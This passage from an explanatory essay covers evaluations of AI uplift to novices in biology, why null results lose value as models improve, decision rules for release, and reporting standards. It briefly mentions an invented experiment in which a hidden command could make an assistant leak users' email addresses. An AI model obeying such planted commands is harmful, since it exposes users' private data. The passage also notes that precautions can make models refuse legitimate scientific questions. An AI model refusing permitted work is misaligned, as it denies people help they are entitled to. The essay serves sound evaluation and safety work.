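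That small shift seems reasonable. The result was a surprise, but an outbreak depends on many things the trial didn't measure, such as whether anyone skilled enough wants to cause one. The forecasters had also said beforehand how various results would change their estimates, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia. The commentary concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That conclusion fits both this result and the trial's, which at first seem to contradict each other, although only ten people did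 the written and multiple-choice tasks.

But some of the failures in the laboratory came from choosing the wrong materials or method, rather than from physical errors. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Many of them, though, had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method.

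That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. Better advice might not have raised everyone to 41%, because people who chose well may also have been better with their hands. But choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, so a model that gave the right answer could have removed one of the main obstacles.

### Why null results expire

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not make, and handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models could therefore find a larger benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

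A null result quickly loses its value as new models are released. Suppose a strong null result has left a 10% probability that a model can give novices substantial help. Suppose also that each new generation has a 30% chance of gaining that ability if the previous one lacked it, and that later generations never lose it. The probability is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 37%, for the next generation and 56% for the one after. The 30% is invented, but with any plausible figure for a fast-improving technology, the chance that newer models have gained the ability will soon outweigh the experimental result. A positive result stays informative for longer because models seldom become less capable.

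No published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory experiment with 2026 models. The nearest newer evidence is a pilot from another field, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The study was small and tested a different skill, but it shows that the help people get can change considerably from one model to another.

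In a personal post for METR (2026), a co-author of the biology trial proposes running such trials about every six months, with quicker tests in between. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so a full trial for every release isn't realistic. The trial cost $1.9 million, and the post describes skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money. The proposal works only if developers can tighten safeguards after release, which they can't do once they've published a model's weights.

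The expiry date is easier to set for an attack experiment. The invented registration names two exact versions of the assistant, and its verdict applies to those. When the developer releases another version, the old result is only a starting point for judging it, and 200 new trials will usually cost far less than a laboratory trial. A weakness, unlike a capability, can disappear between versions, so a confirmed result needs retesting too.

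### Treating "inconclusive" as "present"

An operator can't leave the decision open in the way that a researcher can leave a hypothesis open. Let *p* be the probability that the change has seriously weakened the model. Releasing it risks the cost of a miss, and holding it back risks the cost of a false alarm. Holding it back is cheaper on average when

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

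If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should act as if the weakness exists whenever its probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. Starting from even odds, a result of 3 successes in 20 against 2 in 20 leaves the 15-point rise about 40% probable, so the operator should act. A result of 12 in 100 against 10 in 100 leaves it about 2% probable, which is low enough to release the model if only a rise that large would matter. If the operator knew only that a test with 90% power had found nothing significant, the probability would be 10%, which is too high to justify a release.

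The verdict on the small experiment is still "inconclusive". Treating the weakness as present is a decision based on the consequences of being wrong, and a write-up that reported the weakness as "confirmed" would mislead the next researcher. A third option, often available, is to delay the release briefly and run more trials.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. The biology trial later found no significant benefit. That result doesn't make the precautions a mistake, because the trial did not rule out a modest benefit and later models are more capable.

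Acting before there is proof also leaves time to build safeguards. According to the METR post, recent filters for questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts building them only after a trial confirms the danger may have to delay its next release.

An operator that treats "inconclusive" as "present" may still be able to release part of the product. In the invented experiment, the operator could release the changed assistant without access to users' email addresses, so that a hidden command could not make it reveal them.

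Herley's argument implies a weakness in this policy. If every inconclusive result triggers a precaution and no result can lift one, precautions will accumulate regardless of the evidence. They have drawbacks, such as making models refuse legitimate scientific questions, which according to the METR post will probably matter more as models become more useful to scientists. The operator should therefore register what would lift a precaution as well as what triggers it. In the invented experiment, the rule could keep the change out of the product until an experiment passes every gate and gives an upper limit below 15 points.

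### What model reports should disclose

Outsiders can check such a rule only if the developer publishes it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard with 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models. Its first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

Under one of the standard's criteria, developers should state what evidence would have falsified their conclusion about a model's risk. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Under another criterion, they should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they set those ranges before the test. In the standard's example, a score below 60% on an easy test is strong evidence that the capability is absent, while a higher score is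 only weak evidence that it is present. A null result on an easy test can be informative because a capable model would have passed.

The standard also requires developers to say how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. If they will publish its weights, they must also make predictions for the next 12 to 24 months. For full credit, they must predict when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. Readers of such a report would know roughly how long they could rely on its null results.

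McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess only the quality of reporting, so a developer can comply fully while running poor tests. In another of their examples, an imaginary developer registers five warning signs and will raise the model's risk level if at least three appear. One sign is that novices succeed at least 30 percentage points more often with the model's help. In the biology trial, that would have required the success rate to rise more than fivefold, from 6.6% to over 36%. The condition is falsifiable and properly registered, but a model could triple novices' success rate without meeting it.
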